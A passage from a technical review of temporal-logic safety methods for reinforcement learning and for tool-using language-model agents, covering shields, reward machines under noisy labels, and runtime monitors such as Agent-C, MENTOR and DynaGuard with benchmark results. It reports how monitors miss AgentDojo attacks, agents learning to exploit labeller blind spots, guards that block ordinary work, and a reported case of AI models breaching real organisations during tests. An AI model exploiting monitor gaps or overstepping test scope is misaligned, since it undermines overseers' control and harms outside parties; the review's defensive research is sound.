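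A shield enforces rules fixed in advance, and learning from a formula usually produces a policy for that formula only. Other researchers train a single policy that takes the formula as an input, so a user can give it a new task without retraining it. *PlatoLTL* traces this line of work to LTL2Action (2021), which feeds the formula's structure into a neural network and updates the formula by progression.

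DeepLTL instead translates the formula into an automaton and extracts from it a list of subgoals, each with a condition to reach and a condition to avoid. For "fetch the parcel and then go to the door, without a collision on the way", the list is (reach *parcel*, avoid *collision*), then (reach *door*, avoid *collision*). StructLTL, a 2026 successor, writes these conditions as small logical formulas, which helps the network handle complicated combinations.

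In StructLTL, the policy trains on many such lists. Its reward is 1 for completing the last subgoal, −1 if the condition to avoid becomes true, and 0 otherwise. When a user supplies a new formula, the program builds an automaton for it, searches for a path that satisfies the formula, and gives the policy the list of subgoals along that path. The policy can follow a formula it has never seen because it has practised on similar lists. It also favours paths that finish early, since training discounts later rewards.

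*PlatoLTL* extends this approach to propositions that contain numbers, such as "the gripper is at position (x, y, z)". Some earlier methods divide the range of numbers into cells, often hundreds or thousands, and learn a separate code for each. Others add the numbers to the policy's observations, so the policy has to learn which numbers belong to which part of the formula. In PlatoLTL, a small network converts the coordinates directly into part of the goal description, so the policy can apply what it learns at one position to nearby positions.

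Even so, a robot arm that moves at random will almost never pick up the right cube and bring it to the right place. PlatoLTL therefore adds hints to the reward, based on a function Φ that estimates how close the robot is to its current subgoal. At each step the reward r becomes

r + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where γ is the discount factor and a state includes the automaton's state. When the program adds these rewards over a whole run, the Φ terms cancel except for the first one, which is the same for every policy. (If the run ends early, the program sets the last Φ to zero.) The hints can therefore speed up learning without changing which policy is best.

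A poor hint can still waste time. For "hold the cube and be at the target", the simplest hint uses whichever of the two conditions is further from being met. This drew the gripper to a point between the cube and the target. The designers fixed this by changing the hint to reward the grasp first and then the movement to the target.

The tests covered about thirty templates for tasks that end, with 512 episodes of up to 2,000 steps for each. Averaged over ten training runs, the success rates were:

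| Simulated task | Lowest and highest success rate across templates |
|---|---|
| A four-legged robot walks between coloured zones | 94.9–99.7% |
| An agent crosses a grid with areas of radiation | 85.5–99.9% |
| Two drones fly between points in space | 84.4–96.2%, with hints |
| A robot arm picks up cubes and places them | 75.7–97.1%, with hints |

The arm's success rate was near zero without the hints, but the first two tasks hardly needed them. The user can choose any numbers for each template, so the possible formulas are unlimited, but the tests covered a modest number of formula structures. For tasks that never end, such as patrolling, the tests counted visits to accepting states.

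These results are strong for tasks this complex, but they don't measure safety, because entering a forbidden zone and running out of time both count as failures. The arm failed in about a quarter of episodes on its hardest template. A shield could block the forbidden actions, but it would need a model of the arm and would rely on the same labels.

Zhang, Zhou and Kan (2026), in *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, train the network that reads the formula directly from the reward, instead of adjusting it only through the controller's errors. They report success rates 15% to 45% higher than existing methods on manipulation tasks the agent had not seen, and also tested the method on a real robot. One of their longer examples asks a robot to visit yellow, black, white and red zones in that order. Their method handles only formulas that a finite trace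 can satisfy, so it covers "eventually open the lid" but not "never collide" over unlimited time.

### Where the labels came from

In all these studies, researchers wrote the conditions for the labels, and a program evaluated them.

| Study | Examples of labels | What the program read |
|---|---|---|
| Alshiekh and colleagues | Robot hits a wall; car is near a wall; oxygen is low | Grid coordinates, the car's position, the emulator's state |
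| Jansen and colleagues | Ghost catches Pac-Man; forklifts collide | Positions on a map |
| Carr and colleagues | Agent collides with a robot | A list of bad states in the model |
| Giacobbe and colleagues | Player loses a life; gun overheats | Lives and score in the emulator's memory, screen images |
| *PlatoLTL* | Arm holds a cube; drone is at a point | The simulator's state |
| Zhang and colleagues | Robot has grasped the lid | The simulator's state, through assumed "event detectors" |

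Temporal-logic methods work when the labels are given. Shields eliminated violations on grids and in simple games when their models were exact, and a single policy can now follow dozens of kinds of formula it was not trained on. The main limits were computation, as in the largest Pac-Man maze, and the difficulty of finding rewards, as with the robot arm.

The simulated experiments do not measure how accurate labels would be in the real world, because none of their labels come from a sensor that could make mistakes. They also give little indication of how much work it takes to produce good labels. Detecting a collision on a grid takes one comparison of coordinates, but labelling collisions on a pavement requires deciding whether touching a shopping bag or a hedge counts, as well as a way to detect the contact.

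For the robot arm, the label "holds the cube" has to be right because it determines whether the arm succeeded, whereas an error in the distance between the gripper and the cube only slows learning, since that distance is used as a hint. PlatoLTL takes the label from the simulator and leaves uncertain and learned labelling functions, which would be a step towards real robots, to future work. On a real arm, engineers would have to decide whether a cube that is slipping from the gripper still counts as held, and then find a sensor that can detect the difference.

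## Experiments with noisy and learned labels

One wrong label can leave a controller with a false record of its task for the rest of a run. Training can make this worse because a learner keeps behaviours that seem to succeed, so it may learn to seek out situations in which the labeller errs in its favour. The proofs about classifiers applied to a fixed perception component and a finished controller. In the experiments below, the controller learns its policy while the labels are uncertain, and in some it also learns the labels or the reward machine.

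### A task whose progress is hidden

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a user supplies a reward machine and that a correct labelling function L exists. The agent cannot consult L and has only its observations and the output of an imperfect labeller, which could be a sensor, a classifier or a large pretrained network. During training the agent also receives the true rewards, which the simulator computes with L. After training it must act without them.

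An agent that sees the whole environment knows both the environment's state s and the reward machine's state u if the labels are exact, but otherwise u is hidden. Li and colleagues prove that the task is then equivalent to a partially observable MDP whose states are the pairs (s, u), and that the choice of labeller does not change which behaviour is best, because the labeller computes its output from observations the agent already has. A good labeller only makes the best behaviour easier to learn.

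Access to L itself can matter more when the agent sees only part of the state, because L may then reveal something new. An agent that sees the full state could in principle work out every label, so L would add nothing. In the paper's counterexample, the world stays forever in one of two states that look alike, and the agent earns a point at each step for choosing the action that matches the state. An agent that sees a label true in only one of the states can earn almost every point, while an agent without the label can only guess.

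### Gold, pyrite and repeated digging

Li and colleagues compare three ways to estimate the state of the reward machine:

- The naive method treats the labeller's most likely label set as correct and moves the machine accordingly.
- Independent belief updating gives each machine state a probability. The new probability of state u is the sum of b(u′) · p(σ) over all old states u′ and label sets σ that lead to u, where b is the old belief and p(σ) is the labeller's probability for σ.
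- Temporal dependency modelling uses a model that predicts the machine state directly from the whole history, often a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next.

In the running example, a robot has to dig up at least one piece of gold and take it to a depot. Four cells of a small grid contain gold and two contain iron pyrite. The robot cannot tell the two apart, but for each cell it has a fixed estimate of the chance of finding gold there.

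That estimate is 0.6 for one of the pyrite cells. The naive method rounds it up to 1, so the robot typically dug there, counted the gold as collected and took the pyrite straight to the depot.

For another cell, the estimated probability of gold is 0.3. Independent updating treats each dig there as a separate chance of finding gold. The probability it gives that the robot has gold is therefore 0.3 after one dig, 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 after two, and 1 − 0.7ᵏ after k, which passes 97% at the tenth dig. The correct probability stays at 0.3, because every dig at that cell brings up the same metal. A robot trained with this method dug repeatedly in the same places before it left for the depot.

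It did so even though its training rewards were correct. The learner estimated the value of each action separately for "has gold" and "has no gold" and averaged the two according to its belief, so overestimating the chance that it had gold made it overestimate the value of going to the depot. For temporal dependency modelling, Li and colleagues used a simple correction in this example, where only the first dig at a cell changes the belief. The robot trained with this method dug at several different cells, which is the sensible strategy.

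Independent updating also cannot lower the probability of a past violation when later evidence rules it out. Suppose the delivery robot gives a probability of 0.5 to having entered the crossing on red, and then learns for certain that the light was green. The automaton has no way out of *broken*, so the formula can never lower that state's probability below 0.5. Such a counterexample shows that independent updating can give a wrong belief when the agent sees only part of the state, however good the labeller is. The naive method has the same limitation because it cannot express doubt. A model of the whole history can give the correct belief if it can be trained well enough.

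### Reversing through a red light

Li and colleagues used neural networks as labellers in the other three tasks. For each task, they trained the networks on 2,000 episodes of random behaviour, for which the simulator supplied the true labels and machine states.

In Traffic Light, a car has to drive along a road, pick up a package and return home. It passes a traffic light on the way and receives a penalty for crossing on red, but only once it is home. Its camera faces forwards, but the car can drive backwards. When it reverses into the junction, its observations do not show the colour of the light.

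The light tends to be red less than half the time, so the labeller's best guess for a car in reverse is that it has not crossed on red. The naive method records this guess as fact, and its agent learned to reverse through the junction even on red, which was faster than waiting. The agents using the other two methods still assigned some probability to a violation, and they learned to face the light and wait for green.

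Li and colleagues kept training the labeller on the agent's own driving, but more data would not have fixed it because the camera still pointed away from the light. The labeller's average accuracy would not have revealed the problem either, because the policy controlled how often the agent entered situations where the light was out of view.

In Kitchen, independent updating failed and the naive method succeeded. A robot starts in the foyer of a house and has to leave the house with the dishes washed, the stove wiped and the rubbish emptied. Each chore is already done with probability 1/3, but the robot cannot see which ones are done until it enters the kitchen. Independent updating treats every step outside the kitchen as a new 1/3 chance that a chore is done, so its estimated probability for each chore is 1 − (2/3)ᵗ after t steps, or 98% after ten. Opening the kitchen door and doing a chore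 each carried a penalty of 0.05, and the agent learned to wander outside the kitchen without cleaning anything.

The labeller's estimate of 1/3 was correct at each of those steps, and so was the reward machine, but the rule that combined them was wrong. The naive method rounded 1/3 down to "not done". This was incorrect whenever someone had already done the chore, but it sent the robot into the kitchen, where it could see what remained. An engineer who tested the methods on only one of these tasks would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which is safe.

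In the last task, Colour Matching, a learner could avoid the situations where the labeller was unreliable. A simulated robot car has to touch the pillar whose colour an instruction names, out of 18 possible colours, and then enter a portal. On random drives, the naive and independent methods estimated the machine state poorly and were least certain when the car was near the distance at which a pillar counts as touched. All the trained agents nevertheless did well, and Li and colleagues suggest that they could drive closer to the pillar. Driving closer reduces the uncertainty and also helps complete the task, whereas in Traffic Light the shortcut led into the blind spot.

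On all the tasks, the agents with temporal dependency modelling learned roughly as fast as an agent with the true labels and ended with similar rewards. An agent with a memory but no reward machine made little progress on any of them, so the task structure was useful even when the labels were uncertain.

The successful method's model predicts the states of one particular reward machine, so a new task needs a new model. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the same work, notes that a labeller for individual propositions could in principle serve any task that uses them. The later paper adds that some moves of a reward machine may occur too rarely to learn from. For a safety rule, these are likely to include the most important moves, since a delivery company, for example, will have few recordings of its robots hitting people.

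### GPT-4o as the labeller

A general-purpose model that reads images could replace a classifier trained for one environment. In 2024, Li and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o. They drew Traffic Light as a coloured grid and asked the model for the colour of the cell that contained the car. GPT-4o had no training on the task, but estimates of the machine state based on its answers were nearly as accurate as those from the custom labeller, and much more accurate than those from an untrained network.

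The test used 100 recorded drives by a random policy. No agent learned from GPT-4o's labels, so the result does not show whether a learning agent would have found situations that GPT-4o mislabels. GPT-4o also had to name a colour in a clean drawing, which is much easier than finding a traffic light in low sun.

GPT-4o is now several generations old, and a newer model may well read difficult images better. But when a car is in reverse, its camera would still point away from the light. In that case, it would be more useful to have a labeller that reports when it cannot tell, and a method that keeps this uncertainty instead of converting it into a definite label.

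### Shields that use the labels' probabilities

The shields discussed earlier permit or block each action. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, instead make an action less likely in proportion to its estimated risk. A user writes logical rules that define which actions are safe in which circumstances, and a classifier supplies a probability for each circumstance. A probabilistic logic program combines them into P(safe | s, a), the probability that action a is safe in state s. If the original policy chooses a with probability π(a | s), the shielded policy chooses it with probability

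π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) · P(safe | s, a) / Σ_b π(b | s) · P(safe | s, b)

where the sum in the denominator runs over all actions b.

Suppose the delivery robot's classifier gives a probability of 0.8 that the light is red, and the policy would go with probability 0.6 and wait with probability 0.4. Waiting is safe, and going is safe only if the light is not red. The shielded policy goes with probability

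(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 1) ≈ 0.23

If the classifier's 0.8 is accurate, the chance of entering on red falls from 48% to about 18%. A shield that blocked any action with a risk above 3% would still have made the robot wait.

Under the softer rule, P(safe | s, a) changes smoothly, so the learner can adjust its network to increase the probability of safe behaviour as well as the reward. A shield that only permits or blocks actions provides no gradient for this. In experiments, Yang, Marra and colleagues found that their agents learned safer and more rewarding policies than agents with other shields. The method accounts only for uncertainty that the classifier reports, so if the classifier gives a red light only a 0.05 probability of being red, the formula barely restrains the robot.

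### Learning the reward machine from noisy labels

All these methods need someone to write the rules or the reward machine. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, published this month, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) use a program called Prob-IRM to infer the machine from runs with uncertain labels.

It starts by turning sensor readings into probabilities. In one of their examples, a robot in an office of 108 cells has a coffee sensor that is right 99% of the time, whether or not coffee is present. Only two cells have coffee. When the sensor fires, the probability of coffee is

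(0.99 × 2) / (0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 106) ≈ 0.65

because false alarms from the other 106 cells are so common relative to real detections.

After each run, Prob-IRM draws ten possible label sequences according to these probabilities. The run's outcome (goal reached, failure or neither) is known with certainty. ILASP, a program that learns logical rules from examples, then searches for a reward machine that assigns the correct outcome to each sequence. It chooses the machine with the lowest sum of rule length and penalties for misclassified sequences. The penalty is higher for sequences that occur more often, so ILASP can choose a machine that misclassifies a rare sequence that probably came from a sensor error.

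Meanwhile, the agent trains a policy, using independent belief updating to estimate its progress. When the current machine predicts the outcomes of runs too poorly, ILASP searches for a new machine.

Parac and colleagues tested sensors whose readings were right with probability 1.0, 0.9 or 0.8. They used three tasks in the office and three in a space full of moving coloured balls. They compared their method with an agent that had a correct handwritten machine and the same noisy labels, a method that learns a machine but ignores noise, and a recurrent network with no machine.

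| Task | Prob-IRM | Learner that ignores noise, with noisy labels | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take coffee to the office | Matches the handwritten machine at all noise levels | Much worse than without noise | Never succeeds consistently |
| Take coffee and mail to the office | Similar to the handwritten machine at all levels | Worse still | Fails |
| Visit four places in order | Succeeds at 1.0 and 0.9, less reliable at 0.8 | Fails | Fails |
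| Touch red, green and blue balls in order | Succeeds at all levels | Much worse than without noise | Learns much more slowly |
| Touch the same balls, with blue at any point | Matches the handwritten machine | Worse than without noise | Learns more slowly, then succeeds |
| Touch red, green, blue and cyan balls in order | Succeeds at all levels | Fails, even without noise | Fails |

In these tests, only the sensor for the first item was noisy, except in the second task, where both the coffee and mail sensors were. Real systems rarely have one noisy sensor among perfect ones, so the further tests are more informative.

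Prob-IRM did better than the handwritten machine in the coffee task when every sensor was noisy. At each step there was some chance that the sensors falsely reported coffee and the office, and independent updating added these chances up. A run stopped once the belief that the task was over reached 0.5, which could happen before the robot had delivered anything. The machine learned by Prob-IRM built up this belief more slowly. Under noisy labels, a machine that correctly represents the task may not be the best one to train with.

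Parac and colleagues also replaced the simulated sensors with simple classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. They measured each classifier by its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are right with the share of real cases it finds. A perfect classifier scores 1. The average scores were 0.94 for coffee, 0.72 for the office and 0.59 for the cells the robot must avoid. Both Prob-IRM and the agent with the handwritten machine learned policies that were clearly worse than the best possible, and Prob-IRM did slightly worse than the other agent. The handwritten machine was correct by construction, so errors in the formula cannot explain why the agent using it fell short.

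Longer tasks were even harder. With each sensor correct 80% of the time, agents learned to visit up to three places in order, but performance began to fall at four places and collapsed at five. If each visit needs one correct reading, the chance that all are correct is 51% for three places and 33% for five, and false detections between visits lower it further. This leaves ILASP with too few clean examples of success.

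The method assumes that each reading is new evidence, the same assumption that misled the mining robot. If the agent in the office stays at the cell where the coffee sensor fired, its belief that it has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96, although it has learned nothing new. Parac and colleagues acknowledge this and report minimal practical impact in their experiments. It could matter more elsewhere, because Prob-IRM also computes the training rewards from the belief, so an agent could earn reward by staying where an unreliable sensor keeps firing.

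A learned machine can also be wrong when every label is right. If the task is to get coffee and then go to the office, and the only route to the office passes the coffee machine, every run that reaches the office succeeds. The simplest machine that fits these runs therefore requires only reaching the office. It classifies every run so far correctly, but if someone opened a second door, the robot could arrive without coffee and the task would still be marked as done. This error is in the learned formula, so better sensors would not remove it.

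### Learning where each proposition is true

An agent can try to improve uncertain labels as it explores, instead of tolerating them. In *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022), agents keep a probability for every proposition in every cell of a map and update it by Bayes' rule with each sensor reading. Suppose a sensor reports "office" with probability 0.8 in offices and 0.2 elsewhere. Each positive reading multiplies the odds that a cell is an office by 4, so three of them turn even odds into 64 to 1.

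The agent treats a proposition as true where its probability is at least 0.5 and infers the smallest reward machine that fits these labels and the rewards so far. When the probabilities have changed enough, it discards the machine and the policy and starts again with the better labels.

Verginis and colleagues prove that the policy converges to an optimal one if the estimated labels are all correct after some point and each episode lasts at least 2^(|S|+1) · (|V| + 1) − 1 steps, where |S| is the number of cells and |V| the number of states in the true reward machine. For a map of ten cells and a machine with four states, that is 10,239 steps. For 100 cells with the same machine, it is more than 10³¹, so the theorem describes what happens in the limit and gives no usable training time.

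The experiments used floor plans of real houses and much shorter episodes, of at most 1,000 steps. One task was to go to a bedroom or an office and then to the kitchen. On 75 plans, agents with arbitrarily chosen sensor error rates needed about as many steps as agents whose error rates came from a trained network. When the labels were not updated, the search for a machine took so long on 12 plans that Verginis and colleagues left those plans out.

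The simulation's setup helps explain why the agent succeeded with such poor sensors. The simulator drew readings from the same error rates that the program used in Bayes' rule, and the agent received readings about the whole map at every step. Even if a sensor is barely better than chance, thousands of independent readings with a known error rate are informative when combined. A real classifier that mistakes a particular storeroom for an office, however, will probably do so every time, and three such readings would leave the agent 98% sure of the wrong label.

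Rewards can expose some wrong labels. In one of the paper's examples, an agent earns a reward for bringing coffee to an office without touching an obstacle, and a sensor falsely reports an obstacle in a free cell. The route through that cell earns the reward, while a route through real obstacles does not. Apart from blanks and repeats, both routes produce the same labels: coffee, obstacle, office. A machine that assigns rewards from those labels would have to both reward and not reward the same sequence, so the labels must be wrong.

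Other errors do not show up in the rewards. In a second example, the agent may bring either coffee or water, and the sensor reports water as coffee. A machine that does not distinguish the two fits every reward, so the mistake does no harm until somebody sets a task that requires water.

The same limit applies to *Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024), which learns to label images without labelled examples. It makes a known reward machine probabilistic, then adjusts an image classifier until the machine's output matches the observed rewards. If two propositions are interchangeable in a task, the rewards cannot distinguish them. The paper includes a method for finding such ambiguities from the formula before training.

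*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) learns the propositions from a limited set of labelled trajectories, then trains agents on new reward machines that combine these propositions, using the learned labels to determine the rewards. New tasks therefore don't need a true reward, but the agent also loses the signal that could correct it when it finds a situation in which the labeller errs, because its record of progress and its reward now depend on the same labels.

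### What training still requires

| Method | Reward machine | True labels in training | True rewards in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal dependency modelling | Given | Yes, with the machine's true state at each step | Yes |
| Prob-IRM | Learned | No, but the sensors' error rates | Only the outcome of each run |
| Verginis and colleagues | Learned | No, but the sensors' error rates | Yes |
| *Neural Reward Machines* | Given | No | Yes |
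| *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* | Given | For a limited set of trajectories | No |

Temporal dependency modelling provides the best evidence that an agent can perform as well as one given true labels, but it also needs the most true information in training. Prob-IRM needs less and reached similar results with mild noise in simulated sensors, but it fell short with trained classifiers and with longer tasks. Every method had some source of truth besides uncertain observations, whether labels, rewards, outcomes or exact error rates.

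A simulator provides all of these automatically. On a real pavement, a true penalty for crossing on red requires somebody to know the colour of the light at that moment, which the labeller could not supply. Engineers can train the policy in a simulator and then deploy it without true labels, as Li and colleagues intend. But the policy will have learned to cope with the simulated camera's blind spots, and the real camera may have different ones.

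As in the experiments with given labels, the researchers chose the conditions that make a label true. In Colour Matching, the car counts as touching a pillar when it comes within a set distance of it, although an onlooker might say the two never touched.

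## Experiments with rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by calling software tools. The model writes the name of a function, such as *send_email* or *delete_file*, with its arguments, and a program runs the function and returns the result. The log of these calls and results is the trace. A monitor checks each proposed call against the rules, given the log so far, and blocks any call that would break one. Because the log records every call exactly, it is easy to establish without a sensor that the agent called *delete_file*, but harder to establish whether the file was confidential.

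Several groups have built such monitors since 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes one of them and notes that Amazon has recently added support for temporal policies.

### From a sentence to a monitor

Take the rule "never send a file outside the company before approval". It needs two propositions. *Export* is true when the agent calls a tool that sends a file to an outside address, and *approved* is true when a manager approves. With the weak "until", the rule is

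¬export W approved

An equivalent version uses the past operator O, "once", which is true if its proposition holds now or held at an earlier step:

G (export → O approved)

Both versions have the same flaw, because a single approval permits every later export of any file. The author of the rule probably meant one approval per file, which requires a parameter f:

for every file f: G (export(f) → O approved(f))

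*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) uses a first-order temporal logic, which allows rules to have parameters. To enforce a rule about file approval, the monitor only has to keep a list of approved files.

| Proposed call | Labels | Files approved beforehand | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email the budget to a colleague | {} | None | Run |
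| Email the budget to the auditor | {export(budget)} | None | Block |
| Ask the manager to approve the budget; she agrees | {approved(budget)} | None | Run |
| Email the budget to the auditor | {export(budget)} | Budget | Run |
| Email the salary list to the auditor | {export(salaries)} | Budget | Block |

Without the parameter, the monitor would let the agent send the salary list. The logic can also limit how long an approval lasts. In one example from Kekatos and colleagues, consent is valid for 24 hours, so the monitor allows an export 12 hours after consent but reports a violation if the same export happens after 48 hours.

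An agent can always obey this rule by sending nothing, so the monitor does not need the backward calculation that the water tank required. *LEANGUARD* (2026) proves, for its own language of past-time rules, that the program evaluating a rule returns true exactly when the log satisfies that rule. The proof holds whatever the propositions mean.

### Rules that work on names and records

In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) write each rule as a trigger, a check and a response. For example, before a bank transfer, the monitor checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. Most of their example rules concern the current tool call, but a check can also use earlier steps.

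In one test, Wang and colleagues used a language model that directs a robot arm. The benchmark, SafeAgentBench, pairs hazardous tasks, such as pouring a mug of water onto a laptop, with safe ones, such as pouring it onto a houseplant. They wrote 12 rules by hand for 250 hazardous tasks. The rule for pouring stops the arm unless the target is on a list of objects that may get wet. The agent's plan names the target, so the check only has to look up that name in the list.

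Without the rules, the agent carried out up to 79% of the hazardous tasks, depending on the type of hazard. With them, it carried out none, and its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Each check took about a millisecond, while an average run took 9.8 seconds. The rules were based on detailed descriptions of the risks, so the result doesn't show how well they would work against a hazard nobody had described.

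Other systems for language-model agents use methods from the earlier sections. *LogicGuard* (2025) checks an agent's steps in household tasks and Minecraft against a Büchi automaton. *ProbGuard* (2025), formerly Pro2Guard, learns a Markov chain of the agent's behaviour and intervenes when it predicts a violation.

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, tested rules about the sequence of tool calls. Their system, Agent-C, makes the model generate a different call whenever the proposed one would break a rule. They used τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, and translated its written policies into formal rules. One rule requires the agent to identify the customer before it opens an order. Agent-C checks that an earlier customer look-up succeeded and that the shop's database lists this customer as the order's owner.

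The table gives the results on the 115 shop tasks for an agent based on the open model Qwen3-32B. DynaGuard is a language model that checks each call against the written policy.

| Guard | Runs that obeyed the policy | Tasks completed within the policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% |
| AgentSpec, with rules by Kamath and colleagues | 84.1% | 37.4% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |

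Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C allows complies with the formal rules, so the 100% mainly confirms that the program works as designed. The second column is more informative. Compared with no guard, Agent-C more than doubled the number of tasks the agent completed properly, while DynaGuard reduced it. The stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed the policy in 77.4% of runs on its own and in all runs with Agent-C, and its task completion rose from 71.8% to 75.2%.

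Correctly blocking an action can still leave a task unfinished. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) report an example in *MENTOR*. A user asked for a business-class seat on a short flight, which the company's manual allows only for urgent reasons. AgentSpec's rules blocked the booking in 13 of 20 runs, but in five runs the agent booked nothing rather than an economy seat. *MENTOR* addresses this with a shield that also suggests a permitted call.

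In MENTOR, a language model first translates the manual into temporal-logic formulas and limits on the calls' arguments. Because the manual also imposes duties, such as archiving a security scan after installing software, the program solves a game like the one for the water tank. The solution shows which calls to block and which would help to fulfil an open duty. The agent may not end the task while a duty is open, unless it has reached a fixed limit on calls.

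Anand and colleagues ran each task five times and counted it as a success only if all five runs succeeded. The shield raised GPT-5.4 mini's success rate from 62% to 77% on office IT tasks and from 34% to 61% on airline tasks. MENTOR's text-based shield added little delay on the IT tasks, where an agent based on Llama 3.1 took 0.59 seconds per proposed call without a guard and 0.73 seconds with the shield. The same agent took 3 seconds with DynaGuard and 31 seconds with Progent, in which a model can rewrite the rules during the run.

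### When the log does not contain the answer

Kekatos and colleagues replayed logs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers try to misdirect agents that handle email, money and travel. They wrote five general rules and assigned labels by searching for keywords in the tools' names. One rule requires approval before an export, so it depends on a record of approvals, which many logs lack. Together, the rules flagged 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks, but also 29.3% of the 123 harmless runs.

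None of the 6,899 AgentDojo logs contained an approval, because the user gives the agent one instruction at the start and cannot approve anything later. *Approved* was therefore always false, which reduced G (export → O approved) to G ¬export, and the monitor flagged ordinary emails as well as harmful ones. A better logic would not have fixed this. On another benchmark, STAC, three monitoring programs flagged the same 347 of 483 attacks.

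Kekatos and colleagues got better results for bank transfers when they replaced "approved" with a proposition that the logs did contain, "the payee appears in earlier account records". The transfer rule then flagged 24% of harmless banking runs, down from 44%, but it also caught fewer of the successful attacks, 70% instead of 79%.

Approvals are more common in τ-bench, where the user and the agent hold a conversation. Kekatos and colleagues found that in 52.5% of its 1,980 recorded runs, the user explicitly gave permission before the agent changed any data. But users give permission in their own words, which have to be interpreted. Kamath and colleagues gave their agent an extra tool, *action_confirmed*, which records an approval in the log. This makes approval easy for the monitor to check, but the record may be wrong if the agent misunderstands the user.

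Propositions about software range from syntactic ones, which a program can check from the form of a call or a stored record, to semantic ones, which depend on what a text means or what an action would do.

| Proposition | What settles it |
|---|---|
| The agent called *delete_file* | The name in the log |
| The recipient is outside the company | The address and a list of the company's domains |
| The order belongs to this customer | The shop's database |
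| The user approved the export | An approval record, or an interpretation of the user's words |
| The file is confidential | A mark on the file if someone has added one, otherwise a judgement of its contents |
| The request is harmful | A judgement of the request and its likely effects |

Even labels based on keywords in tool names can be wrong. The keyword "ack", meant to identify approvals, also matched the names of unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack. After Kekatos and colleagues fixed this and a similar mistake, the rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks, up from 61.6%. They also compared the keywords with hand-made labels for 54 tool names. About 90% of the categories that the keywords assigned were right, and the keywords found 84% of the categories in the hand-made labels. A company could avoid most of these errors by listing what each of its tools does.

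Definition errors occur in software too. Wang and colleagues also tested their rules on an agent that writes and runs code, using instructions from a benchmark of risky tasks. The rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 (17%) harmless. These included all 24 programs flagged for unsafe deserialisation, rebuilding a data object from stored bytes without checking where the bytes came from. The monitor had correctly detected the operation, but in the case the paper describes, the bytes were fixed in the program and could do no damage.

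Rules about tool calls are of little use against harms in the content of a message. Kekatos and colleagues ran their five rules on R-Judge, a collection of agent logs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. The rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe logs and 16.3% of the safe ones. Most of the unsafe logs involved problems such as bad advice, misinformation or leaked private information, which cannot be detected from the order or type of the calls.

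### Language models as judges and labellers

Developers often use a second language model for semantic questions. It can act as a judge, which reads the log and decides whether the agent has broken a rule, or as a labeller, which only decides which propositions are true at each step so that the rule can be checked with a formula. *ShieldAgent* (2025) also separates labelling from rule checking, first using a set of tools to assign truth values to propositions.

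*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) compared judges and labellers on logs from three text-based simulators, in which agents delivered packages, cooked meals or did science experiments. The simulators supplied the true labels. Labellers combined with temporal logic found violations more reliably than judges did, and even small models used as labellers matched or beat the largest models used as judges. The judges' accuracy fell as the relevant events moved further apart and as the number of rules and propositions grew.

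This is good evidence for leaving the reasoning about time to the logic, but a proposition such as "package 1 has arrived" is much easier to label than "the request is harmful". Alamdari and colleagues proved that their monitor reports only real violations, assuming a perfect labeller. They also built a version for imperfect labellers, which resets after each reported violation so that one wrong label does not make the rest of the run count as a violation.

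Judges can also be inconsistent. In the business-class task, Anand and colleagues found that DynaGuard blocked the forbidden booking in 12 runs and allowed it in two. In another task it blocked 50 calls in a row, including simple flight searches, because it mistakenly treated a rule about confirming certain changes as if it covered every call. On the IT tasks, an agent based on Qwen3 succeeded in 62% of individual runs without a guard and in 34% with DynaGuard.

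MENTOR uses a language model as a labeller. Before the first call, the labeller turns the user's request into facts, such as the destination and whether the trip is urgent. Later it sorts free-text results into fixed categories, such as "500 km or more". Anand and colleagues varied the labeller but kept the formulas and the agent, Qwen3, the same. The table shows the share of tasks for which all three runs succeeded.

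| Labeller | "Sneaky Sasquatch" tasks | Shop tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 35% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70% | 39% |
| Small Qwen3 model trained on GPT-4.1's labels | 68% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 | 7% | 42% |
| Qwen3.6 | 2% | 40% |

In the shop, the choice of labeller made little difference. In the other domain, the agent did worse with a shield that used a poor labeller than with no shield at all. Without a shield, it succeeded in all five runs on 33% of tasks. This is probably because the shield derives the agent's duties from the labeller's interpretation of the request, so a wrong interpretation can lead it to block correct calls and recommend incorrect ones.

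Qwen3's success rate on the IT tasks also fell, from 64% to 34%, when a weaker model translated the manual into formulas. Poor labels caused a larger drop in "Sneaky Sasquatch", but the two results come from different domains, so they do not show whether formulas or labels are harder to get right in general.

Even a good labeller can be sensitive to wording. To produce training data, Anand and colleagues had a model paraphrase 160 texts three times each and asked GPT-4.1 to label the results. It gave 39 of the 480 paraphrases (about 8%) a different label from the original, though some of those paraphrases may have changed the meaning.

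Other propositions depend on facts outside the conversation. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). To apply a rule such as "never act against a target outside the test", someone must establish which targets are in scope, and an address in a log is not enough to do that.

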